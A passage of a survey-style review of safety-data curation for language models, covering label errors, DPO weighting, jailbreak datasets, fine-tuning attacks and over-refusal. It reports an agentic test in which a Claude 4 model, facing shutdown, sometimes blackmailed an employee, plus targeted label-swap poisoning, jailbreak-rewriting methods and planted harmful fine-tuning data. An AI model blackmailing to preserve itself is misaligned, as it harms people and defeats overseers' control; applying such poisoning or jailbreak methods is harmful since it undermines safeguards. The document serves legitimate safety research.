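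In another experiment, they swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, which are the clearest safety examples. Swapping 0.5% of all pairs this way lowered the smaller model's safety score from 92.3% to 83.1%, and swapping 5% lowered it to 71.8%. Swapping a random 5% left the score at 92.8%. The targeted swaps barely affected the model's judgment of ordinary conversations, so a general quality test would not have revealed the damage. A curator who can check only a few hundred labels should therefore start with the highest-scoring pairs.

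### Correcting or reweighting doubtful pairs

Some methods keep doubtful pairs and change how the model learns from them. SafeDPO, which *BSO* (2026) describes, swaps the labels if the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. Swapping can't fix a pair in which both responses are harmful, and by the audit's figures it would correct only about 1,000 of the 92,840 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF.

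Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, weight each pair by how likely its label is to be right. They estimate this from the model's internal activity as it processes the two responses. If the confidence is 0.9, the training puts a weight of 0.9 on the labeled order and 0.1 on the reverse. At 0.5, the two orders count equally, so the pair no longer favors either response. (The published formula swaps the two weights, apparently by mistake.)

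A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an average unsafe rate of 25.7% after ordinary DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF and 21.4% after the full method. But Deng and colleagues' full method also replaces the dataset's responses with new ones from the model itself, and ordinary DPO on these new pairs already lowered the rate to 22.8%. About two-thirds of the improvement came from the new responses and their ranking, and the other third came from the weights.

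### Who should write the answers

It seems natural to take the chosen responses from the best model available. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that this can backfire. They started with six base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and gave each some SFT on general and safety data. They then built seven sets of pairs from the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, trained each model on each set with DPO, and tested it on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o graded the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got a 5. The averages over the six models are:

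| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen response | Model's own | 57 |
| Larger model's | Model's own | 55 |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54 |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 28 |
| Dataset's chosen response | Dataset's rejected response | 26 |
| Best from all eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22 |
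| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14 |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses mentioned in the table. Pairs written entirely by the model being trained gave the lowest rate for all six models. The same pattern held with prompts from HH-RLHF. When the pairs were built from general instructions instead, the source of the responses made almost no difference to scores on general tests.

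The ranking depends partly on how one measures safety. Wang and colleagues also measured attack success with a keyword test, which checks for stock refusal phrases. On this test, the pool of eleven models did best, with an average attack success rate of 36%, compared with 54% for self-written pairs. The GPT-4o grades are probably more reliable, because a model can decline safely without using those phrases.

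Wang and colleagues think that the mixed pairs make the task too easy. GPT-4o's answers have a recognizable style, and a simple linear classifier could tell them from the model's own almost perfectly. During DPO, the training error on these pairs fell close to zero within the first few steps. The model could reduce its error by imitating GPT-4o's style, without learning what makes an answer safe. The best results came from pairs that the classifier could separate only moderately well. Pairs it could hardly separate did worse, perhaps because the responses differed too little in safety.

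The team couldn't identify the stylistic cues responsible. They took the pairs that combined the dataset's chosen responses with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's own responses, and corrected one difference at a time. The attack success rate was originally 51%. It was 49% after matching the average lengths, 60% after removing formatting quirks, and 53% after matching the responses' relevance to the prompt.

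The labels may also explain this. In the three worst sets, the model's own response was always labeled as rejected, whether or not it was worse. These models had already received some safety training, so some of their responses were probably safe. Two of the sets shared the same chosen responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, many of which are harmful according to the audit by Kumar and colleagues. The attack success rate was 26% with the dataset's own rejected responses and 57% when the model's responses replaced them. Some of the pairs with the model's responses may have taught it to prefer a harmful answer to its own refusal.

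If so, mixing sources is less dangerous when a judge checks each pair. The pool of eleven models included GPT-4o and four larger models, but a reward model ranked the responses. The rate was 22%, still worse than 14%, so the source of the answers may matter even when the ranking is sound. Threshold and gap filters would also catch many of the wrong labels. Arif and colleagues pair a safer model's answers with the original model's own, as in the worst sets, but filter the pairs before training.

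### Whether to drop hard pairs

Pairs also differ in how difficult they are for a model to learn, and researchers disagree about what to do with the hardest. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue for dropping them. They measure difficulty by the DPO error on pairs that a model has not yet seen:

m = β × (rise in log-probability of chosen − rise in log-probability of rejected)

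error = log(1 + e^(−m))

The rises are relative to the frozen reference model, and β is a constant. If m is 2, the model clearly favors the chosen response and the error is 0.13. If m is 0, the error is 0.69, and if m is −2, it is 2.13.

The team split the data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They repeated this for a total of three runs, averaged the scores and kept the easiest 50% of the pairs. On general instruction data, this raised a Mistral model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9%, and a Llama 3 model's from 15.5% to 25.3%. The method tends to favor longer answers, but the gains remained after a correction for length.

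Most of the benefit came from dropping the hard pairs, since presenting the easy ones in order or at random made little difference. Larger models could handle more of the hard pairs. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

Gao and colleagues argue that most hard pairs are not mislabeled, because swapping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help. But the swap would also have made every correct label in that group wrong, so many of the original labels could still have been wrong. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position and keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps, on the grounds that a model has most to learn where it is uncertain.

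Kumar and colleagues keep the hard pairs but introduce them later, an approach called curriculum learning. They first let the untrained model answer each prompt, then compare the embedding of its answer with those of the two responses:

margin = similarity to chosen − similarity to rejected

A pair with similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 has a margin of 0.5 and is easy, while a pair with similarities of 0.4 and 0.7 has a margin of −0.3 and is hard. The researchers sort the pairs from easy to hard and train in three stages, one for each third of the data. Each stage starts with its easiest pairs and gradually adds the rest. After each stage, the current model replaces the frozen reference model.

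They tested this on PiKacHHU with the same three models they used to compare risk categories. The figures are averages over three sets of harmful prompts and three training runs.

| Training order | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Random (ordinary DPO) | 23.5 |
| Fixed, from easy to hard | 19.3 |
| Three stages, random within each | 19.1 |
| Growing pool, no stages | 13.9 |
| Three stages with growing pools | 9.9 |

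The growing pool contributed most. It also makes the method more like that of Gao and colleagues than it first appears, because the curriculum trains less on the hard pairs, although it keeps them. Easy pairs enter the pool early, so the model sees them more often. If training draws evenly from the pool, about three-quarters of the draws under the published schedule come from the easiest half of the pairs in the version without stages.

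Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the curriculum would still work with less data. They removed pairs at random from each third, so the mix of easy and hard pairs stayed the same.

| Training | Llama, harmful (%) | Qwen, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, all pairs | 23.6 | 32.9 |
| Curriculum, 50% of pairs | 12.3 | 46.0 |
| Curriculum, 75% of pairs | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| Curriculum, all pairs | 11.4 | 4.0 |

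The curriculum did better with 75% of the pairs than ordinary DPO did with all of them. The Qwen model did better still when the curriculum used every pair, so this doesn't show that the other quarter was redundant. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the results vary. With the full curriculum, the same Qwen model averaged 4.0% here but 13.3% in the main experiment, which split the data slightly differently.

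The two teams also mean different things by "hard". Gao and colleagues call a pair hard if a model still ranks it wrongly after training on similar data, which may mean the comparison is ambiguous. Kumar and colleagues call a pair hard if the untrained model's answer resembles the rejected response, which in safety data often means the model complies with a harmful request. Dropping such pairs would remove the cases where *DataRx* suggests the model has the most to learn.

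Gao and colleagues tested their method only on general instructions, and hard pairs did more damage in a dataset with known label errors than in a cleaner one. A safety curator should therefore check the labels of the hardest pairs before dropping any for being hard.

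## Effects on robustness to jailbreaks, unfamiliar situations and later fine-tuning

A model that refuses plain harmful requests may still fail when a user disguises one, in situations its training didn't cover, or after someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. Different data helps with each of these problems.

### Jailbreaks

In 2024, public safety datasets contained few good jailbreaks. *WildTeaming at Scale* counted the tactics used in prompts to disguise a harmful request. Prompts in three popular safety datasets contained about two tactics on average, while jailbreaks written by real chatbot users contained more than six. GPT-4 extracted 105,438 uses of tactics from 16,854 of the user-written jailbreaks, and clustering reduced these to 5,688 distinct tactics.

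The WildTeaming method has a language model rewrite plain harmful requests with random combinations of jailbreak tactics. Some rewrites drift to another subject, and others are no longer harmful. For instance, a request to track an ex-partner's phone could turn into a general question about how location sharing works. Pairing that question with a refusal would teach a model to refuse harmless requests, so two classifiers remove off-topic and low-risk rewrites. Without them, the method needed 3.6 attempts on average to find a jailbreak that worked on one 7-billion-parameter model. It needed 3.0 with the off-topic filter alone, 2.6 with the low-risk filter alone and 2.5 with both. These figures don't measure how the filters affect training.

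The team used this method to build WildJailbreak, which has four types of example:

| Form of prompt | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Jailbreak | 82,728 | 78,706 |

Each harmful jailbreak comes with the refusal written for its plain version, while the harmless prompts come with ordinary helpful answers.

To find out what each type of example contributes, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full mixture had 50,000 of each type. The table's first three result columns show attack success rates. The online jailbreaks come from Do-Anything-Now, and the last two columns use WildJailbreak's own test prompts.

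| WildJailbreak examples added | Plain requests (%) | Online jailbreaks (%) | WildJailbreak jailbreaks (%) | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak form only | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 |

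Training on plain prompts gave the best protection against plain harmful requests, but more than half of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak still succeeded. Training on prompts in jailbreak form stopped nearly all of those jailbreaks, but a fifth of the plain harmful requests still succeeded. A filter that keeps only one form would therefore leave the model more vulnerable to the other.

Adding harmless examples to the harmful ones prevented over-refusal and also cut the success rate of online jailbreaks from 36.7% to 14.0%. One possible reason is that a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks can learn to refuse anything that looks like a WildJailbreak prompt, which doesn't help against jailbreaks in another style. When the training data also includes harmless prompts in the same style, the model has to learn to recognize what the user is asking for. The full mixture probably also had more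 examples, which may explain part of the difference.

WildJailbreak's test prompts came from the same generator as its training data, so the low rates in that column overstate robustness. The online jailbreaks are a more independent test, but not fully independent, because WildTeaming took its tactics from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which *Tulu 3* later found to overlap heavily with Do-Anything-Now.

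The researchers also tried older public safety data, including HH-RLHF. With this data, plain harmful requests succeeded 66.0% of the time, more often than with no safety data. The researchers suspect that many of the "preferred" answers were not good in themselves, which fits the later audit by Kumar and colleagues.

Training on 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made the model much safer, but it needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general instructions, to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts correctly. The paper doesn't describe trying to choose the best examples at each size, so fewer might be enough if they were well chosen.

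Later studies support including jailbreaks in the training data. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), safety training on plain harmful prompts protected reasoning models substantially against three simple types of attack, but less against WildJailbreak. Training on an entire dataset of safety reasoning gave a similar attack success rate, so more data of the same kind did not solve the problem.

Selecting jailbreaks that currently work on the model also helps, but it makes the model refuse more harmless prompts. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, scored each prompt by how often the model's own answers to it were harmful, then trained the model on the hardest prompts, paired with its own safe answers. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell to between 1% and 3%, from 11.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 20.1% for a 3-billion-parameter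 one. But the models refused between 74% and 94% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, up from between 14% and 22%. Adding an equal number of such harmless prompts to the training data reduced refusals to between 30% and 51% in the larger model and between 52% and 72% in the smaller one, but raised the attack success rate by two to six percentage points. With this mixed data, training on the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half reduced successful attacks by 35% to 50%.

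Variety in the training data also affects robustness, as it did in TRIDENT's experiment with mixed attack styles. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) generated harmful answers and used them as negative examples, which a model learns to avoid. Ordinary random sampling of the answers lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 36%, and a method designed to produce more varied answers lowered it to 24%. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* similarly attributes the limited robustness of earlier training methods to negative examples that all show much the same harmful behavior.

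Safety training can lower a model's attack success rate without removing the underlying weakness. Mixture-of-experts models process each token with only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that ordinary safety training can teach such a model to route jailbreaks to experts that are already safe, leaving the unsafe ones unchanged. When they restored the original routing, the safety gains collapsed.

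The researchers' own method trains the experts that successful jailbreaks activate most. To find these experts, they compare plain harmful prompts with disguised versions of the same prompts. They keep a pair only if the model refuses the plain version and complies with the disguised one, and they repeat this check in every round of training. This isolates the effect of the jailbreak by excluding topics that the model handles badly even without a disguise.

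### Unfamiliar situations

Safety training can't include an example of every situation a model may face, and Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of chats, but people also used the models as agents. In one test, set in a fictional company, a model acting as an email agent learned that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and it sometimes tried to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than behavior that the training had rewarded by mistake.

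To find out which data would close the gap, they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Misbehavior (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Scenarios like the test, good behavior | 30 | 15 |
| Scenarios like the test, good behavior and good reasons | about 30 | 3 |
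| The same, larger set | 85 | 1 |
| Difficult advice | 3 | about 1 |
| Difficult advice, answers not rewritten | about 3 | 19 |

The first dataset contained about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like the test. A judge model had removed every transcript in which the assistant misbehaved, but training on the rest helped surprisingly little. Filtering with Anthropic's reward model worked even worse.

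Kutasov and colleagues then improved the answers by giving the model extra instructions while it generated them, such as to think carefully about its role and to be open about its uncertainty. They removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both datasets, but in the new one it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. The misbehavior rate fell to 3%, and the result was similar when every dataset had the same number of transcripts.

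A filter that checks only what the assistant does would give both kinds of transcript the same grade. STAR-1's rubric comes closer to measuring the difference, because two of its three criteria apply to the reasoning. However, Kutasov and colleagues generated better answers instead of selecting them from a pool, so it's unclear whether filtering with a stricter judge could have achieved the same result.

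In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user, not the assistant, faces a dilemma, for example because breaking a rule would help them reach a reasonable goal. The assistant only gives advice and has no tools. Although these conversations are quite unlike the test, 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

Most of the benefit came from the last step in producing the data. In that step, Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the prompts raised the rate to only 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

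Training on scenarios like the test improved the test results but not the results of separate automated audits, so developers who do this may lose a warning sign without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. Among the experimental models, the one trained on difficult advice did best overall in an automated audit. Its dataset differed from the others in both its prompts and the way the answers were written, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

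In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues varied the context of the training examples. They started with reinforcement learning on ordinary chats that contained harmful requests or jailbreaks. They then added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts (the developer's instructions to the model) to some of these chats. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never needed. The model's behavior in the three test scenarios improved somewhat faster with these additions. The researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could be responsible. The result suggests a risk in deduplication, because a filter that compares only users' messages would treat the new versions as copies and delete them.

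The effect of a dataset also depends on what the model has already learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the principles they should follow. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

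Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they acknowledge that other scenarios could still lead to harmful behavior. Seven months later, the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since training on the dataset of test-like scenarios also generalized poorly. But Lindsey's assessment is a reason not to assume that the advice dataset's success extends to untested situations.

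### Choosing safety examples for later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a safe model to solve mathematics problems can make it less safe, even if the data contains nothing harmful. *DataRx*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports this in three models across most of seven tasks. Safety fell much more at a higher learning rate, which ordinary users have a reason to choose because it also tended to improve task performance. A common remedy is to mix a small number of safety examples into the new training data.

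Pham and colleagues' method for choosing which examples to add, behavior-aware sampling, selects them by how the answer responds to the prompt, in addition to using the category quotas described earlier. They compared four types of example: refusals of harmful requests, safe but cooperative answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests. They added 50 examples of each type separately to 20,000 ordinary instructions. Adding refusals of harmful requests made the model safest.

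The full method spreads these refusals evenly over the harm categories. Jailbreaks from a large benchmark succeeded 20.4% of the time with 150 examples chosen this way, 27.4% with 150 random safety examples, and about 58% with none. With 1,000 examples, the rates were 6.3% for the method and 7.1% for random selection. The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% more data, but that reduction matches a result with 100 added examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

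The main model in these experiments appears to have been a base model, which had little safety training to lose. But the method also beat random selection in Llama and Qwen models that had already learned to follow instructions, so it may help models keep safe behavior as well as learn it.

DataRx looks for examples that teach the model something it can't yet do. The researchers first average a model's internal activity over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers. They can then calculate a refusal score for any answer:

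R = similarity to the average refusal − similarity to the average harmful answer

They calculate this in every layer of the model and take the mean. An example's value is the difference between two such scores:

value = R(answer in the dataset) − R(model's own answer)

Suppose the dataset's refusal scores 0.3. If the model's own answer scores −0.2, the example has a value of 0.5. If the model already refuses and scores 0.25, the value is only 0.05. DataRx keeps the examples with the highest values.

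Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They took the safety examples from either BeaverTails or another public dataset, Aegis. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks and three safety tests.

| Safety examples added | Llama 3, 8 billion (%) | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion (%) | Mistral, 7 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
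| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, longest answers | 50.2 | 56.7 | 86.4 |
| BeaverTails, behavior-aware | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, longest answers | 53.7 | 57.3 | 83.1 |
| Aegis, behavior-aware | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Adding random BeaverTails examples made all three models less safe than adding none, probably because some of the answers are bad. Training on the longest answers greatly reduced safety, even when they came from Aegis. Selecting by length had worked well for general instructions in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, so a selection method that works for general instructions can be dangerous for safety data.

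Behavior-aware sampling is a fairer comparison than random selection because, like DataRx, it uses only refusals of harmful requests. DataRx beat it in every column, though by a smaller margin than it beat random selection. Zhang and colleagues also tested the scoring rule on its own. Ranking BeaverTails examples by only the refusal score of the dataset's answer led to an attack success rate of 6.7% in the Llama model. Subtracting the score of the model's own answer lowered the rate to 3.2%.

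The choice of dataset could matter more than the selection method. Random examples from Aegis protected the Llama and Mistral models better than the examples DataRx chose from BeaverTails. Adding more Aegis examples sometimes raised the attack success rate again. The researchers suspect that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk, which DataRx's ranking does not prevent.

### Relevance and diversity in SPARD

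Some users add harmful examples to their fine-tuning data on purpose. Quality filters do not reliably catch deliberately planted examples, because many look harmless and well written, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!*

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, try to protect the model even when such examples get through. They choose safety examples that are relevant to the user's data but different from one another. An example's relevance is its highest embedding similarity to anything in that data. The method then applies determinant selection, as DOG-DPO does, with this strength for each example:

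strength = relevance^β

The researchers set β to 4 because most relevance scores were above 0.9 and hard to tell apart. Raising the scores to the fourth power widens the gaps between them, turning 0.95 and 0.90 into 0.81 and 0.66.

SPARD also changes the training. After each step on the user's data, it measures the model's error on a safety example. If the error is above a fixed limit, it corrects the parameters by

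correction = −(error − limit) / |g|² × g

where g is the gradient of the safety error. For small changes, this is just enough to bring the error back to the limit. SPARD also caps the size of the correction. Removing the cap made a Qwen model safer but lowered its accuracy in mathematics from 85.8% to 81.9%.

To test the method, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned this 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and added harmful examples equal to 10% of the data. Without a defense, the average attack success rate rose from 19.0% to 87.9%. They then compared several ways of choosing safety examples, each time adding a number equal to 3% of the fine-tuning data.

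| Safety examples | Ordinary training (%) | With the correction step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.6 | 15.9 |
| Least relevant | 82.1 | 58.8 |
| Most relevant | 74.6 | 16.5 |
| Relevant and diverse | 74.9 | 9.5 |

With ordinary training, SPARD's selection was no better than random selection, and the model remained very unsafe. The correction step provided most of the protection. With that step, selecting examples for both relevance and diversity cut the attack success rate by six to seven points more than selecting them at random or for relevance alone.

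In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues varied how similar the safety examples were to the user's data. The attack success rate fell from 68.8% at low similarity to 11.4% at fairly high similarity, then rose to 16.6% at extremely high similarity. They attribute the rise to redundancy, since the most similar examples cover only a narrow range of harms.

### When similarity weakens protection

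An earlier study seems to contradict this preference for relevant examples. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that safety training lasts longer if its examples are unlike the later task. They started with base models and taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For the safety part, they used either all 7,774 examples from a pool based on BeaverTails or a subset chosen by its similarity to the later task. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on that task and measured how often they answered harmful prompts unsafely. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with subsets of 5,000:

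| Later training data | Most similar (%) | Random (%) | Least similar (%) | All 7,774 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| Summaries of conversations | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| 100 requests for lists | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| 100 harmful examples | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 64.0 |

Before the later training, the unsafe rate was about 7% for every subset. The least similar examples gave the most durable protection in three of the four rows, but they beat the most similar ones by only three to five points. The largest difference, 10.3 points, came when the researchers also mixed safety examples into the general instructions. In one exception to the pattern, with subsets of 1,000 examples and general instructions as the later task, random selection did worse than choosing the most similar examples.

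Hsiung and colleagues think that later training on similar data easily overwrites safety training on a narrow range of examples. This conflicts with SPARD less than it seems to, because Hsiung and colleagues selected examples for the original safety training, while Chen and colleagues selected examples to use during the later training, when they can directly counteract its harmful effects.

"Similar" also meant different things. The user's data in the SPARD experiments contained planted harmful examples, and a safety example about poison is probably closer to a planted example than to a mathematics problem. The safety examples came from the same datasets as the planted ones, so the most relevant may have been good answers to nearly the same harmful questions. Similarity to the later data offers no such advantage when that data is harmless.

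Chen and colleagues compared their selection with the most and least similar examples, chosen using Hsiung and colleagues' method. But they added every selection during the later training, so the comparison doesn't test whether dissimilar examples make the original safety training more durable. A developer could use dissimilar examples in the original training and relevant, diverse ones later, though neither team tested that combination.

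The original developer often doesn't know what others will use the model for, so can't tell which safety examples will be dissimilar to their data. In experiments by Hsiung and colleagues with no added defense, keeping all 7,774 examples protected the 7-billion-parameter model better than any subset of 5,000. The same was true of a 13-billion-parameter model on three of the four tasks, and on the fourth the full set was within half a point of the best subset. A developer without a specific task in mind would probably do more harm than good by dropping a third of the safety data to reduce similarity.

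## Effects on helpfulness, needless refusal and style

A developer who keeps all the available safety data, as the results of Hsiung and colleagues suggest, may end up with a model that refuses harmless requests. Safety training can also weaken a model's general ability, and filters can unintentionally change the length and tone of its answers.

### How much safety data is too much

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on the amount of safety data. They took 2,000 hostile questions that people had asked an Anthropic model and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them as instructions and write safe answers, most of them refusals. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca mixed with between 100 and 2,000 of these safety examples.

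Without safety data, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 44 of 50 malicious instructions unsafely. Adding 100 safety examples made its answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. With 2,000, more than half of its answers to 50 harmless XSTest prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", were needlessly cautious. Scores on standard tests of general ability hardly changed. For example, accuracy on a reading comprehension test went from 77.2% to 77.1%.

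Over-refusal was already rising before the training data reached 2,000 examples, the largest amount the team tried, though Li and colleagues cite this result as if 2,000 were a threshold. Models trained on prompts phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on prompts phrased as instructions.

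The number of safety examples and their share of the data rose together in this experiment, from 0.5% to 9%. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese and separates their effects. The developers first increased the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled.

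They then kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and raised the share of general data from 10% to 60% in six training runs. Over-refusal fell until the share reached 50% and rose again at 60%, though that rise could be noise because each share was tested only once. Safety held steady up to 30% and weakened from 40%.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in their work on DataRx, when they added safety examples to mathematics problems. Changes to the mixture that made attacks less successful generally also made the model refuse more of XSTest's harmless prompts.

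### Why safety-only data teaches over-refusal

If alarming words appear in the training data only in prompts answered with refusals, a model may learn to refuse because of those words. A guard filter that removes every harmless prompt leaves no examples to correct this. A judge that grades only safety adds to the problem, since it can give a refusal the top score regardless of the question.

In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found signs of such shortcuts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The model refused to give a recipe for a "dangerous cake" that could "explode with flavor" at a party, but complied when the researchers changed "dangerous" to "bold" and "explode" to "burst". A gradient analysis showed that "dangerous" and "explode" had contributed far more to the refusal than words like "recipe".

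General instructions do little to correct these shortcuts if they rarely contain the alarming words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful training prompts, extracted the cues that set off refusals, and wrote harmless prompts using the same cues. Adding 248 of these prompts balanced safety and over-refusal better than adding about 22,000 Alpaca instructions, which left the models refusing many harmless requests. A lack of such cues may also explain why 20,000 Alpaca instructions did not prevent over-refusal in the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, who suspected that their data lacked examples like those in XSTest.

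WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts in jailbreak form for the same reason. When Gupta and colleagues added such prompts to their training data, their 8-billion-parameter model also refused fewer ordinary harmless requests (14% to 17%, compared with 32% to 36% without them).

### Generating harmless look-alikes

A useful look-alike has to be alarming enough for a model to refuse it and still be harmless. The team behind *FalseReject* used several language models to produce such prompts:

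1. One model lists the people, places, objects and ideas in a harmful prompt from an existing dataset. It makes several lists and picks the best.
2. A generator uses the list to write a harmless prompt that looks unsafe.
3. A second model judges whether the prompt is really unsafe and explains why. The generator uses the explanation to write a more deceptive prompt in the next round.
4. Four other models answer the prompt. It passes only if at least one of them refuses.
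5. A final model confirms that the prompt is harmless.

The team then removed near-copies and balanced the prompts over 44 categories. Their cosine threshold of 0.5 was lower than in any project compared earlier. A low threshold is less risky here than in a mixed set because all the prompts are supposed to be harmless. Human annotators helped select the 1,100 test prompts, but the team relied on the automated checks for the 15,000 training prompts.

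Each answer distinguishes the safe reading of the request from the unsafe one, responds to the safe reading in detail, explains the concern about the unsafe one, and ends with a caution.

Wu and colleagues instead improve each prompt by a process modeled on evolution. GPT-4o rewrites a seed prompt in several ways, for instance by adding a misleading context, sensitive words or strong emotion. It then combines parts of the most successful versions. At each step, GPT-4o also checks that the new prompts are harmless. The target model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, answers each prompt several times, and the prompt's score is the average of

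log(probability that the answer is a refusal) + λ × average log-probability per token

A separate classifier estimates the probability that the target model's answer is a refusal. The score adds the natural log of that probability to λ times the answer's average log-probability. The second term favors prompts that the target model refuses with confidence. With λ at 1, an answer with an average log-probability of −0.3 scores −0.11 − 0.3 = −0.41 if the classifier's estimate is 90%, and −1.91 if it is 20%. The search usually continues from the highest-scoring prompt, but it sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

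This method produced the 3,000 examples of EvoRefuse-Align. GPT-4o wrote a helpful answer and a refusal for each prompt, so developers can use the dataset for SFT, or for DPO with the helpful answer as the chosen response. Three people checked a related test set and on average considered 93% of the prompts safe, 5% debatable and 2% unsafe. If the training set had the same share of unsafe prompts, about 60 of its 3,000 prompts would be unsafe requests paired with answers meant to be helpful.

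### Mixing look-alikes into the training data

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on TRIDENT-Core, which contains only harmful prompts, with and without added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. GPT classified the responses as refusals or answers.

| Training data | HarmBench refused (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless XSTest refused (%) | EvoRefuse test refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
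| None | 95 | 60 | 10 | 66 |
| TRIDENT-Core | 100 | 81 | 55 | 98 |
| With look-alikes from OR-Bench | 98 | 70 | 10 | 44 |
| With EvoRefuse-Align, SFT | 96 | 74 | 7 | 25 |
| With EvoRefuse-Align, DPO | 95 | 67 | 5 | 23 |

Higher numbers are better in the first two columns and worse in the last two. TRIDENT-Core alone made the model refuse more than half of XSTest's harmless prompts, and adding EvoRefuse-Align brought the rate below its starting point. Adding it also reduced the gain in safety. Jailbreak refusals rose by 21 points with TRIDENT-Core alone, but by only 14 with the SFT mixture and 7 with the DPO mixture. The last column overstates the benefit of EvoRefuse-Align because the same method generated both the training and the test prompts, using the same Llama model as its target.

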